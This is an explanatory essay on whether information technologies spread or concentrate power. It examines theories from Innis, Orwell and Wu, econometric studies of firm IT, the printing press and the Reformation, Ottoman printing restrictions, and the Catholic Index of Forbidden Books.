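# When information technologies have decentralized power rather than centralized it

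## What it means for an information technology to spread or concentrate power

Information technologies are the tools people use to record, copy, send and store messages, from clay tablets and printing presses to radio transmitters and computer networks. Historians and social scientists study their political effects because rulers, churches and companies depend to some degree on controlling who can speak to whom and who knows what. The same tool has weakened one government's control and strengthened another's, and has sometimes done both in one country a few decades apart. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has renewed interest in the subject, and forecasters have confidently predicted both that it will spread power and that it will concentrate it.

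### Power, and three things that can diverge

Power is the ability to get others to act or stop them from acting, including by deciding what they can say, know or organize. A technology decentralizes power when it increases the number of independent people or bodies who can exercise a given kind of power without another's permission, and centralizes power when it reduces that number. Recentralization is the return of power to a few people or bodies after a technology has spread it.

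Engineers also use these words to describe the layout of a network. In 1964 Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, described three layouts: centralized, decentralized and distributed. He wanted military commands to survive a nuclear attack, so he favored the distributed layout, a mesh in which messages could be routed around any lost node. Computing has moved back and forth between such layouts ever since. *Centralization vs Decentralization* (Noll, 2025) recounts how engineers first connected many terminals to one shared machine, then millions of people bought their own computers, and now much of their data sits in large data centers. But the political question is who can cut somebody off, and a network's layout only shows who is connected to whom.

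Arguments about a technology's politics also tend to confuse who can produce messages, who owns the means of carrying them, and who gains politically from them. Whether Facebook decentralized power in the late 2010s, for example, depends on which of these is meant. More than two billion people could publish on it, but one company owned the service. Tom Wheeler, in *From Gutenberg to Google*, sees this as part of an old pattern in which networks spread outward while the businesses that use them centralize, as Standard Oil and Sears, Roebuck did with the railroad and the telegraph. The political gains went to several parties. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in Project Syndicate's *Our Infant Information Revolution* (2018), observed that social media had generated new transnational groups, and also that Russia had exploited the same connections to meddle in the 2016 American election.

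### Confident forecasts

In the days of dial-up connections, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama told the television program *Closer to Truth* that "the internet helps to spread power out rather than concentrating it." He reasoned that the newer tools did not reward economies of scale, and that because authoritarians rule by controlling access to information, people who could get it from a computer had a way around them. In *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, the banker Walter Wriston drew much the same conclusion from the merging of computers and telecommunications.

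Nye recalls that in the middle of the twentieth century people expected the reverse, fearing that a central computer would watch everyone, as in Orwell's *1984*. Fukuyama had also been warier at a conference in 1997. In *Conventional Wisdom about Information Technology*, he joked that the stock of such wisdom doubled every 18 months or so, and complained that a lot of it was self-contradictory.

Historical analogy alone does not settle the question. Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, argued that networked computers resembled the printing press more than anything since, and that their effects would therefore be deep, mostly unintended and decades in coming. He concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated, because societies that had regulated the press had suffered for it. He acknowledged that the whole exercise was speculation. A forecast based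 on radio instead of printing may well be different, so answering the question requires several cases and some theory of which features matter.

### Innis, Orwell and Wu

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis (1949) argued in *The Bias of Communication* that a heavy, durable medium carries knowledge well over time but badly over space, and that a light one does the opposite. In *Empire and Communications* (1950, reissued 2007), he concluded that durable media favor decentralization and hierarchical institutions, while light media favor centralization and less hierarchical government. Sumerian scribes wrote on clay, which was hard to transport, and early Sumer was made up of small city-states, each with its own chief priest. Rome gained Egypt's papyrus by conquest and used it to run a large empire. Innis thought that empires flourished when the bias of one medium offset the bias of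 another. Extended to modern tools, his theory conflicts with Fukuyama's hopes, because print, telegraph signals and radio waves all travel easily and so ought to strengthen whoever governs from the center.

Innis's own account of Egypt fits this poorly. Papyrus, the lighter medium, came to compete with stone, and royal authority declined after about 2540 BC. An oligarchy replaced the absolute monarchy, and the priests became much stronger. Innis explained this with another idea, the monopoly of knowledge, in which a class that has mastered a difficult script or medium keeps its position until a more efficient one lets others in. Both ideas are plausible, but they imply opposite outcomes for a medium that is both light and easy to use. Without a rule for choosing between them, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

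George Orwell made a simpler and easier-to-test argument about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945. He proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend toward despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. The musket was effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere, which Orwell thought made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still produce it and smugglers could move it easily. Tanks and bombers needed heavy industry, and by 1939 only five states could wage war on a large scale. The atomic bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, so he expected it to reduce that number further.

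For information technologies, the equivalent of the weapon's price is the entry cost, meaning what a newcomer must spend to produce or send messages. By Orwell's rule, low entry costs should decentralize power and high ones should centralize it. But a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a cheap printing press is of little use if the police can find it. Radio, which the essay also discusses, is harder to fit to the rule, since a cheap receiver lets its owner listen but not reply. Orwell remarked that people had once expected radio to promote international understanding, but that it had become a means of insulating one nation from another.

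Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, looked at how information industries develop, rather than at the properties of the tool as Innis and Orwell did. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he argued that American information industries go through a cycle, "from somebody's hobby to somebody's industry", and from open to closed. Users tire of an unreliable novelty and established firms start to fear for their revenue, then a mogul takes control and imposes order, often with the federal government's help. In time, as The American Prospect (2011) summarizes the argument, the closed empire comes under attack and the cycle begins again. The same review describes a related argument from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that letting anyone build on a personal computer or the internet without permission also lets in viruses, which drive users toward safe appliances tethered to one company.

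If Wu is right, a study of any medium in its first decade will find decentralization, while a study thirty years later may not. Woolley (2010), in *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu*, accused Wu of misreading history, and recalled that phone companies had total control over the software on mobile handsets only four years earlier. One reviewer of *The Master Switch* admired its sweep across 150 years but thought its analysis fell well short of its scope. The criticism has some merit, because Wu's cycle has no timetable, so an industry that stays open can always count as one that has not closed yet.

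### Information and communication inside firms

The best statistical evidence on whether information technology spreads or concentrates power comes from factories. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes tools that make it easier to find things out from tools that make it easier to ask somebody else. A discussion-paper version (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of each. A nurse with good diagnostic information can now treat complaints that once needed a doctor. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters up to war and peace because home was too far away to consult, but ambassadors now take instructions.

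The model behind this is short. Workers face problems of varying frequency, and they learn to solve the commonest ones, up to some point *z*. Learning each further problem costs *a*. A worker who meets an unfamiliar problem asks a manager, which takes *h* units of the manager's time, and each unit costs the firm *m*. The firm should train workers up to the point where the cost of learning one more problem equals the cost of the questions it would save:

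*a* = *h* × *f*(*z*) × *m*

Here *f*(*z*) is how often the last problem learned comes up. It falls as *z* rises because workers learn the common problems first. When information becomes easier to get (lower *a*), the balance moves to a rarer problem, so workers decide more for themselves. When communication becomes easier (lower *h*), the balance moves back to a more common problem, so they decide less and ask more. The same logic applies one level up, between a plant manager and headquarters.

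To test it, a team of 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at more than 4,000 manufacturing firms in 2006. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. Bloom and colleagues could match about 1,000 of the firms, in the United States and seven European countries, to separate records of their software and networks. To measure a plant manager's autonomy, the interviewers asked how much the manager could invest without approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing.

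Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's data on stocks, orders and production into one searchable system. With other factors held constant, plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms that used ERP, and 0.19 less in firms with intranets, the private lines that connect a firm's sites. These effects are modest in practice. Spreading ERP to another 20 percent of firms would raise plant managers' average autonomy by roughly 0.04 standard deviations. On the shop floor, computer-assisted design and manufacturing tools raised the chance that workers mostly set their own pace and tasks by about 10 percentage points. Intranets appeared to lower that chance by about 4 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

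The two tools had opposite effects on local autonomy. If they mattered mainly because they made coordination easier, both should have increased it, and if they mattered mainly because they let headquarters see more of what happened at the plant, both should have reduced it.

### Telling cause from correlation

Firms choose their own software, however, so the companies that bought ERP may have been the ones that already trusted their plant managers. Likewise, a town that acquired a printing press early may already have been richer and more independent than its neighbors.

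One remedy is a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident of geography or timing to compare places that got a technology with similar places that did not. Suppose a ridge keeps a radio signal from reaching one valley but not the next. If the valleys were otherwise alike, the radio probably caused any later difference in how their residents vote.

Another method is to use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects who got the technology but, by assumption, affects the outcome in no other way. Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, was founded in 1972. Firms near Walldorf were more likely to adopt ERP, and there is no obvious reason why being near SAP would otherwise change how much a boss delegates. Among 161 continental European firms, each 2.7-fold increase in distance was associated with a drop of about 0.24 in the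 probability of having ERP and about 0.45 standard deviations in managers' autonomy. Dividing the second number by the first gives the estimated effect of ERP on autonomy, an increase of about 1.9 standard deviations.

That is ten times the simple correlation, which is a reason for suspicion. The paper gives two possible explanations, that errors in measuring ERP had hidden much of its effect or that decentralized plants find ERP harder to introduce. It also reports that distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not its rivals', and did not predict firm size or workers' skills. But distance explains adoption only weakly here. The usual test statistic is about 5, below the common minimum of 10, and weak instruments can produce wildly inaccurate estimates. A second instrument, based on what telephone companies charged for private lines in different countries, supported the centralizing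 effect of intranets but was also imprecise, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

These ideas about firms don't transfer directly to politics, because headquarters can take back the authority it gives a plant manager, whereas a pamphleteer with a press may not need anyone's permission. The distinction between finding something out oneself and asking someone else is still useful outside the firm, including for forecasts about AI, which can help with both.

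### Five questions for every case

These theories disagree about what matters, so it helps to put the same questions to each technology.

1. **What was the entry cost?** This is Orwell's variable. The cost of sending needs separate treatment from the cost of receiving.
2. **Where was the bottleneck?** A bottleneck is a part of the system that all users must pass through and that few can own, such as a trunk line, a licence or a chip factory. A network effect, the tendency of a service to become more useful to each user as more people join it, can create one even where nothing physical is scarce.
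3. **How many authorities could ban it?** Under competing jurisdictions, several authorities sit near one another and none can enforce its ban in the others' territory. A printer or broadcaster may then only need to move.
4. **Could anyone watch people using it?** A tool that lets people speak may also reveal who spoke. Nye's example is the mobile phone, which helps its owner organize and reports its location to the nearest cell towers.
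5. **Who wrote the rules, and when?** Rules that a government makes while a medium still belongs to hobbyists may differ a good deal from rules it makes once a dominant company, or a frightened ministry, has something to protect.

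## Printing in Europe, 1450–1600: how the Church lost control of religious argument

Printing is the standard example of an information technology that weakened an established authority. In 1500 the Catholic Church had no serious rival in Western Europe as a judge of religious truth. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor in Wittenberg, attacked its sale of indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins, along with other abuses. The protest grew into the Protestant Reformation and divided the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German-speaking territories and cities under an emperor. Luther's supporters relied heavily on printed pamphlets. Historians disagree about how much the press mattered, and princes, rather than readers, gained much of the power that Rome lost.

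### A business with portable skills

Printers had been working in China since at least the ninth century. Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg and his partners set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz, on the Rhine. Their workers assembled a page from separate metal letters, inked it, pressed paper against it, and reused the letters for another page. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) recounts that in March 1455 the future Pope Pius II reported seeing Gutenberg's new Bible and found that every available copy had already sold. It was not cheap, but it cost considerably less than a handwritten Bible.

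Type was a printer's biggest expense. Casting it required a particular mix of metals, and printers kept the process partly secret until 1540. In the mid-1500s, a complete set of equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, according to *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019). Paper was expensive too, and printers had to buy it long before the last copies sold. Most printers therefore needed their own money or a backer.

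Printers could copy text very cheaply. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Italy printed almost 1,000 copies of Plato's dialogues, spending three florins on typesetting for every 20 pages. A good scribe charged one florin to write out 20 pages once. Leaving aside paper and the work of pressing, printing was cheaper than hiring a scribe from the fourth copy onward.

Gutenberg's circle were the only printers for about a decade, until his former apprentices and partners spread the trade beyond Mainz. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, describes many early printers as former priests or professors who moved from place to place, first to the big commercial centers and then to university towns. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had made in the previous thousand years. Book prices fell by around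 85 percent, partly because of cheaper paper and oil-based ink.

The Church was one of the printing trade's best early customers. It ordered indulgences, papal decrees and appeals for a crusade against the Turks, and many monasteries took in printers. Craft guilds had no authority over the new trade, and governments mostly left it alone.

No one controlled all printing in Europe. In *New Media, Competition and Growth*, Dittmar counted more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. But local competition was often weak. Through most of the 1500s, about 40 percent of printing cities had a single firm, and only about a fifth had five or more. Where a city had several firms, they often agreed to limit output or keep newcomers out.

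### How a pamphlet outran the authorities

Books were heavy, and water ruined them. The Venetian publisher Benedetto Giunti complained in 1550 that shipments sent by land or sea in winter risked getting wet. It was usually easier to carry one copy to another city and have it reprinted there than to ship many copies, and no copyright law prevented this.

Luther's pamphlets were cheap to typeset and easy to spread. A typical Reformation pamphlet ran to about eight pages, so at the Ripoli press's rate the typesetting would have cost little more than a florin. A traveler could hide a copy in a bag and take it to another city, where a printer could produce a local edition, and copies of that edition could then be carried to the next city. Burning the copies in one city did not stop printers in other cities from making more.

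Luther circulated his theses against indulgences in October 1517. Within months, printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel had published editions, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. In 1521, Nuremberg's council first pressed its printers to stop publishing Lutheran tracts. In Leipzig, Lutheran publishing flourished for several years before the local duke restricted it. Authorities elsewhere tried broader controls, including Ottoman restrictions, the Catholic Index of Forbidden Books and English licensing, but in the Empire of the 1520s a city's or duke's ban had little force beyond its borders. Printers could move to a competing jurisdiction, and they had often moved before for less pressing reasons.

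Many printers cared more about sales than doctrine. In Strasbourg all five major firms printed Protestant works, including the one run by Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic. In 1520 Johann Schott had a success with Luther's *Babylonian Captivity*, and a few weeks later he printed the Pope's condemnation of Luther. Although the Church could buy as much printing as it liked, it could no longer stop its opponents from buying it too.

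### Rubin's test: distance from Mainz

None of this proves that cities turned Protestant because they had presses. Of the 756 European cities in Rubin's data, 30 percent of those with a press by 1500 were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35 percent of those without one. But these raw percentages don't account for printers' preference for large cities, or for the inclusion of countries such as Italy and Spain, where no city converted.

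Rubin therefore excluded places with no religious variation and compared the remaining cities, controlling for features such as population, the presence of a bishop or university, and whether a city answered to a lord. Rubin also controlled for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement.

Churchmen bought and read a great deal of print, so places where the Church was strong probably attracted presses and also resisted the Reformation, which would hide some of the press's effect. To address this, Rubin used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, much as Bloom and colleagues used distance from SAP's home town. Gutenberg's associates spread the craft outward from Mainz, so cities nearby were more likely to get a press. If being near Mainz affected whether a city became Protestant only through the press, distance can separate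 the effect of the press from the effect of a strong Church.

The calculation has two steps:

*Press* = *α* + *β* × log(*distance from Mainz*) + controls

*Probability of being Protestant* = Φ(*a* + *b* × *predicted Press* + controls)

The first step predicts each city's chance of having a press. Each 2.7-fold increase in distance lowered that chance by 18 or 19 percentage points. The second step relates those predictions, instead of the actual presses, to the city's religion. Φ converts the result into a probability. The table shows how many percentage points a press by 1500 added to a city's chance of being Protestant, with and without the instrument.

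| Year | Cities compared | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

In the published version of the paper, Rubin (2014) estimated the effect to be at least 29 percentage points by 1600. The effect declined over the century, probably because more cities acquired presses after 1500, so an early start mattered less. Rulers' political interests also came to matter more, and the Catholic Church began the Counter-Reformation, its own campaign to win back territory.

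The size of these effects is harder to believe, and "at minimum" is too strong. For 1530, using the instrument raises the estimate from almost nothing to 52 points, which implies that the Church's influence was hiding an enormous effect. The test statistic for the instrument's strength is about 11 to 14, only a little above the usual minimum of 10. For 1600, a standard test gives no clear reason to prefer the instrumented estimate to the plain one of 11 points. Another estimation method gives a negative effect for that year, though it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

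Distance from Mainz may also have affected a city in ways other than through its own press. Mainz was the seat of an archbishop who helped elect the emperor, so being near it could have mattered for reasons unrelated to printing. Reassuringly, Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops, governed themselves or grew quickly. But a city near Mainz also had neighbors with presses, and their pamphlets and preachers could reach it. When he counted any press within 10 or 20 miles, the results were broadly similar, though distance from Mainz was a weaker instrument. If neighbors' presses did account for some of the effect, printing still mattered, but more as a feature of a region than of a single city.

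Another explanation for why conversions clustered geographically is territorial politics. Cantoni (2012), in *Adopting a New Religion*, found that German lords were more willing to convert once a strong neighbor had done so. For much of the century, nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestantism, and a powerful Protestant neighbor made converting less risky. Cantoni concluded that such calculations mattered more than access to preachers or Protestant ideas. This fits fairly well with the fading effect Rubin found, since pamphlets could win over townspeople in the 1520s, but a lord often made the lasting decision.

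### One printer or several

Rubin's data record only whether a city had a press. Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, looked at how many printing firms competed in each city. They collected every known book and pamphlet from German-speaking Europe between 1450 and 1600, more than 108,000 publications, and identified the firms from the printers' inscriptions.

A statistical model sorted religious works into Protestant and Catholic after being trained on the language of 459 authors whose allegiance was known. Titles at the time were long enough to contain a lot of evidence of an author's views. One of Luther's included a promise to defend his faith "agaynst the pope and the gates of hell". The model classified 86 percent of the known authors correctly.

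Of more than 190 cities and towns, 55 had printing before 1517, typically with two firms each. Each additional firm just before the Reformation was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content afterward. Dittmar and Seabold later compared cities within regions and found that those with two or more firms went on to publish about 265 more Protestant works between 1518 and 1554 than similar cities with one, while the difference for Catholic works was about three.

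Because lively, open-minded cities may simply have attracted more printers, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers in the decade before the Reformation as a natural experiment. The timing of a death has little to do with a city's religious mood. A master printer's death weakened the firm, which often passed to a widow or heirs without the same contacts, and it could break up agreements among rivals. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate with several smaller ones. Both of the large printers died within a year, and the syndicate dissolved. Newcomers took advantage of such openings.

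Each printer's death in 1508–1517 was associated with about one more firm in the city. These deaths are a much stronger instrument than Rubin's, with a test statistic above 50. Each additional firm led to about 134 more Protestant works and about 56 more Catholic ones, so competition seems to have increased religious publishing on both sides. Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on the two.

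A second printer made a difference because city councils, which mostly opposed reform at first, were also valuable customers. A town's only printer usually printed its official notices and could lose that work by publishing Luther. In a town with several printers, one typically had the council's business and the others had less to lose. None of the known city printers was an early advocate of the Reformation.

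The effect on law depended on who ruled the city. The Empire's free cities largely governed themselves, while other cities answered to a feudal lord. Competition among printers before 1517 strongly predicted whether a lord's city later adopted Reformation laws, but the relationship was fairly weak in free cities. One plausible reason is that discontented merchants and guild members in a lord's city had fewer ways besides print to find out how many people agreed with them.

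The last step in this argument, that pamphlets led to laws, is the least certain. Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as an instrument to estimate this effect, but the instrument became weak once they added detailed controls. When they compared only cities in the same small region, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

These results still change the lesson of the printing press. It made religious argument cheap to copy, but that argument became hard to suppress because printers competed. Having even one printer made a city more likely to publish Protestant works in quantity, so the press itself mattered. But if a city's only printer depended on the council, the council could keep him from printing such works with a contract instead of a ban. Once the city had a second printer, this no longer worked.

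### Eisenstein and the sceptics

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the boldest case for print's importance in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that print both spread Luther's ideas faster and changed the people who received them, giving the urban middle classes more influence and letting readers support a distant cause without knowing any local followers. The German historian Bernd Moeller summarized the strong view as "No printing, no Reformation."

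Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought printing was enormously important, but in *The Coming of the Book* (1958) they dismissed "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". Robert Scribner, a historian of popular religion, stressed how few people could read, perhaps 30 percent even in the cities, and how much of the Reformation spread by word of mouth. In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns questioned how sharply print broke with the past, pointing out that the culture of handwritten copying survived for well over a century after Gutenberg.

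Scribner is right about the public, but his objection is less damaging than it looks, because the clergy and educated laypeople who mostly got the pamphlets first then preached them or read them aloud. Peddlers also called out the titles of illustrated broadsheets to attract buyers, so even passers-by who could not read learned the main point. In Zürich, the reform movement became public when a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in front of Zwingli. The authorities arrested them, Zwingli defended them in a sermon, and the sermon then reached more people as a pamphlet.

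Johns's point matters less here, since the speed of reprinting, which scribes could not match, overwhelmed the authorities. Febvre and Martin were right that print was not a sufficient cause. Cologne was one of the largest printing centers in Germany and stayed Catholic. Other shocks also moved cities toward reform. In *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, Dittmar and Meisenzahl found that outbreaks of plague disrupted local politics and pushed otherwise similar cities toward Reformation laws. The evidence supports a weaker version of Eisenstein's thesis, in which print made a successful revolt much more likely but did not determine where it would succeed.

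### What the princes gained

Governments were using the press for their own purposes before Luther. In Munich, a single printer, Hans Schobser, produced every proclamation printed between 1508 and 1517. From the 1520s, reformed city councils issued laws that reorganized churches, poor relief and schools. The historian Steven Ozment wrote of this change that "the pamphlet became a church ordinance". The reform movement gave city councils more to govern, even though it had begun by defying them.

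Print also helped to standardize language. In the decade before the Reformation, only a third of the works printed in the Empire were in a vernacular such as German. Most of the rest were in Latin, which few people could read. In *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) compared cities that became Protestant with those that stayed Catholic. In the first decade after 1517, religious printing in the vernacular rose by 50 percent more in the Protestant cities than in the Catholic ones, relative to its earlier level. Non-religious vernacular printing followed, and both kinds eventually increased in Catholic cities too. Luther wrote in a form of German that readers in many regions could follow, and among Protestant cities the increase was larger where the local dialect resembled Wittenberg's.

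This weakened the hold of the Latin-reading elite, both clerical and secular. But Luther also demanded that rulers build and maintain German schools, and within a few decades Protestant cities had many more of them than Catholic ones. More people could read an argument for themselves, often because they had learned to read in schools maintained by their government.

The clearest evidence that secular rulers gained is financial. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) treats the Church before 1517 as the only source of the religious approval rulers needed. In return, the Church demanded a great deal of land, tax exemptions and political influence. Protestant reformers needed protection and would accept much less, so rulers could get better terms. Secular lords closed monasteries and took enormous amounts of their wealth, especially in Protestant territories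 but also in Catholic ones.

Labor and construction moved to secular uses along with the money. Cantoni and colleagues traced the careers of university graduates and found that those from Protestant universities shifted from Church careers to secular work, particularly administration. Students moved from theology to law and the arts. Construction records from more than 2,000 German towns show a shift from churches to palaces and administrative buildings. Before the Reformation, the places that would become Protestant showed no such trend.

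Cantoni and colleagues found no comparable shift toward schools and hospitals, or toward military building before 1600, which suggests that lords had not merely taken over the Church's charitable work or spent the money on religious wars. They found the same pattern in territories where an unexpected change of ruler had determined when the Reformation arrived, which makes it less likely that economic change was driving both the Reformation and the princes' gain. Their study measures the effects of the Reformation, not of printing, so the press's share in that gain depends on how much it contributed to the Reformation.

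In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg gave each ruler the legal right to choose the religion of his territory, with exceptions for cities where Protestants and Catholics shared churches. This decentralized power across the Empire, because many rulers and councils could now decide questions that Rome had once decided for everyone. Within a Protestant territory, the effect was closer to centralization, because a prince who had once bargained with an independent Church now controlled much of its property and oversaw its clergy.

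## Printing under restriction: the Ottoman Empire, Catholic Europe, England and China

German printers in the 1520s worked under so many different cities and princes that no authority could stop them all. Printers in Istanbul, Venice and London had much the same equipment, but authorities there controlled the trade more firmly, and the press had quite different effects. Comparing these places helps separate the effects of the technology from those of its setting.

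### The Ottoman Empire

Jewish refugees from Spain brought printing to Istanbul. In 1493 the brothers David and Samuel ibn Nahmias published a code of Jewish law there that ran to more than 800 folio pages. The city's Jewish printers eventually produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters, according to Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. Armenians opened a press in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. But no one in the Arabic-speaking lands printed a book with movable Arabic type until 1706, when a Christian deacon in Aleppo did so, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Ottoman Turks also wrote their language in Arabic script, and they had no press of their own until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to open one in Istanbul. Müteferrika's first book appeared in 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz.

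The Ottomans knew about printing, and the difficulty of printing Arabic script could be overcome. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, point out that European printers used Arabic type from the early 1500s, and that in 1588 the sultan let two Italian merchants import books. The Ottomans were also not hostile to new technology in general. They first encountered firearms in the 1380s, and by the mid-1500s most of the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them.

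Historians long explained the slow spread of Ottoman printing by saying that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in Turkish in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. Many historians now doubt that either order existed. The story goes back to André Thevet, a French friar writing in 1584. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* translates his passage, in which the first decree dates from 1483 and forbids Turks to "consume" printed books, not to make them. A scholar cited the edict in 1911, but five years later another objected that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the rumor from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottoman writers, and from them to modern historians.

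Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edict is doubtful but think some severe restriction existed. Müteferrika petitioned for permission, and the sultan promised in his decree that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. The petition and decree are good evidence that a Muslim printer needed approval in the 1720s, but much weaker evidence of the rule in 1500.

### A model of the ruler's choice

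Coşgel and colleagues argue that a sultan whom people accepted as their rightful ruler could collect more tax at less cost, and that the ulema, the empire's religious scholars, did much to secure that acceptance. One chief jurist in the sixteenth century even ruled that a tithe could lawfully rise to half the crop. The scholars owed much of their authority to oral teaching, in which a student read a text aloud until the master was satisfied. Cheap books would have weakened that authority by letting people learn without a master. Printing might therefore have reduced the share the sultan could collect, even as it made the empire richer.

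In the model, *θ* is the use of the press that the ruler permits, from 1 (none) up to *θ*\* (the most productive use). The country's income is *S*₀ × *θ*, so it rises with use. The ruler collects a share *β*₀ × e^(*γθ*), where *γ* is the effect of printing on the ruler's legitimacy, positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. Revenue is income times share:

*R*(*θ*) = *β*₀ × *S*₀ × *θ* × e^(*γθ*)

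To find the best policy, take the slope of revenue as *θ* rises:

*R*′(*θ*) = *β*₀ × *S*₀ × e^(*γθ*) × (1 + *γθ*)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so revenue grows as long as 1 + *γθ* is above zero. If *γ* is negative, revenue peaks at *θ* = −1/*γ*. When that peak lies beyond *θ*\*, more printing always raises revenue, so the ruler leaves it unrestricted. When it lies between 1 and *θ*\*, the ruler licenses printing up to the peak and forbids the rest. When it lies below 1, any printing reduces revenue, so the ruler bans it.

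Suppose that *θ*\* is 3. The table shows revenue as a multiple of what the ruler would collect under a ban.

| *γ* | Peak (−1/*γ*) | No use (*θ* = 1) | Some use (*θ* = 2) | Full use (*θ* = 3) | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.01 | Free use |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.10 | Licensing up to *θ* = 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.27 | Ban |

In the first row, printing slightly hurts the ruler's legitimacy, but the extra income more than makes up for it. In the second, the ruler would do better with free printing than with a ban but does best with licensing, and the country loses a third of its possible income. In the third, the country loses two-thirds.

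The ruler must also subtract the cost of enforcement from revenue. A ban on a script is cheap to enforce, because an inspector can recognize an alphabet without reading the book. This helps to explain why the sultans tolerated Hebrew and Armenian presses. In Europe, enforcement cost more because printers could move to competing jurisdictions. European rulers also had less to lose, since they had come to depend less on the Church for legitimacy well before Gutenberg, and universities had already ended the monasteries' control of book production. For gunpowder, *γ* was positive, because better weapons strengthened the soldiers who collected many of the sultan's taxes.

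On this account, the sultan relented in the 1720s because the ulema had become less useful to him. A few families had come to dominate the senior posts, and corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation. Provincial notables had taken over much of the work of collecting taxes and winning local support, and their standing did not depend on controlling what people read.

The model assumes a single ruler who cares about revenue and can foresee what printing will do. Printers and readers make no decisions, and every use of the press is ranked on one scale, as if the most profitable books were always the most subversive. More seriously, nobody can measure *γ*. Coşgel and colleagues infer that it was strongly negative in 1500 largely from the restriction they want to explain. The later decline of the ulema offers some independent support, but only from one case.

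Events after 1727 also fit the theory poorly. Ayalon counts 24 titles from Istanbul's Turkish presses by 1800, about 13,000 copies. Coşgel and colleagues count 33 books, still very few compared with the some 30,000 titles that European printers had produced by 1500. Ayalon suspects that printing was largely redundant in a society that prized recitation and gave written texts a limited role. Coşgel and colleagues reply that heavy restrictions continued. Müteferrika's exclusive license barred religious subjects, probably the most popular ones, and the government lifted that ban only in 1802. In the decade after 1831, six new presses opened and printers published 278 books. The license explains the absence of printed Qur'ans well enough, but it less convincingly explains the long periods when nobody printed anything in Turkish.

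The ulema's role is disputed too. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, notes that the chief jurist's ruling on Müteferrika's press appointed three judges to check the books for accuracy, and that senior judges revived the press after his death. The ulema evidently did not object to printing itself, at least once they had a say in what was printed. The permission of 1727 therefore decentralized very little, since it licensed only one printer and put him under the supervision of scholars.

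### The Index of Forbidden Books

The Catholic Church could not keep the press out of Europe, so it tried to control what printers published. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and other Catholic authorities soon followed. The first Roman index, in 1559, condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the faith.

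Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the indexes worked. They matched 2,118 condemned authors to a catalog of about 710,000 editions printed up to 1650, and found that these authors had written 13.5 percent of the editions. For each author, city and decade, they recorded whether any local printer had published the author. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing how the printing of listed and unlisted authors changed after an index appeared. The change for unlisted authors provides an estimate of what would have happened to listed authors without the index.

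Before the Paris index, a typical condemned author had a 2.3 percent chance of being in print in a given city in a given decade. The index lowered that chance by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. An index from Louvain, in what is now Belgium, cut printing by about half. The effect in Spain was tiny, perhaps because the Inquisition had been frightening printers since 1478.

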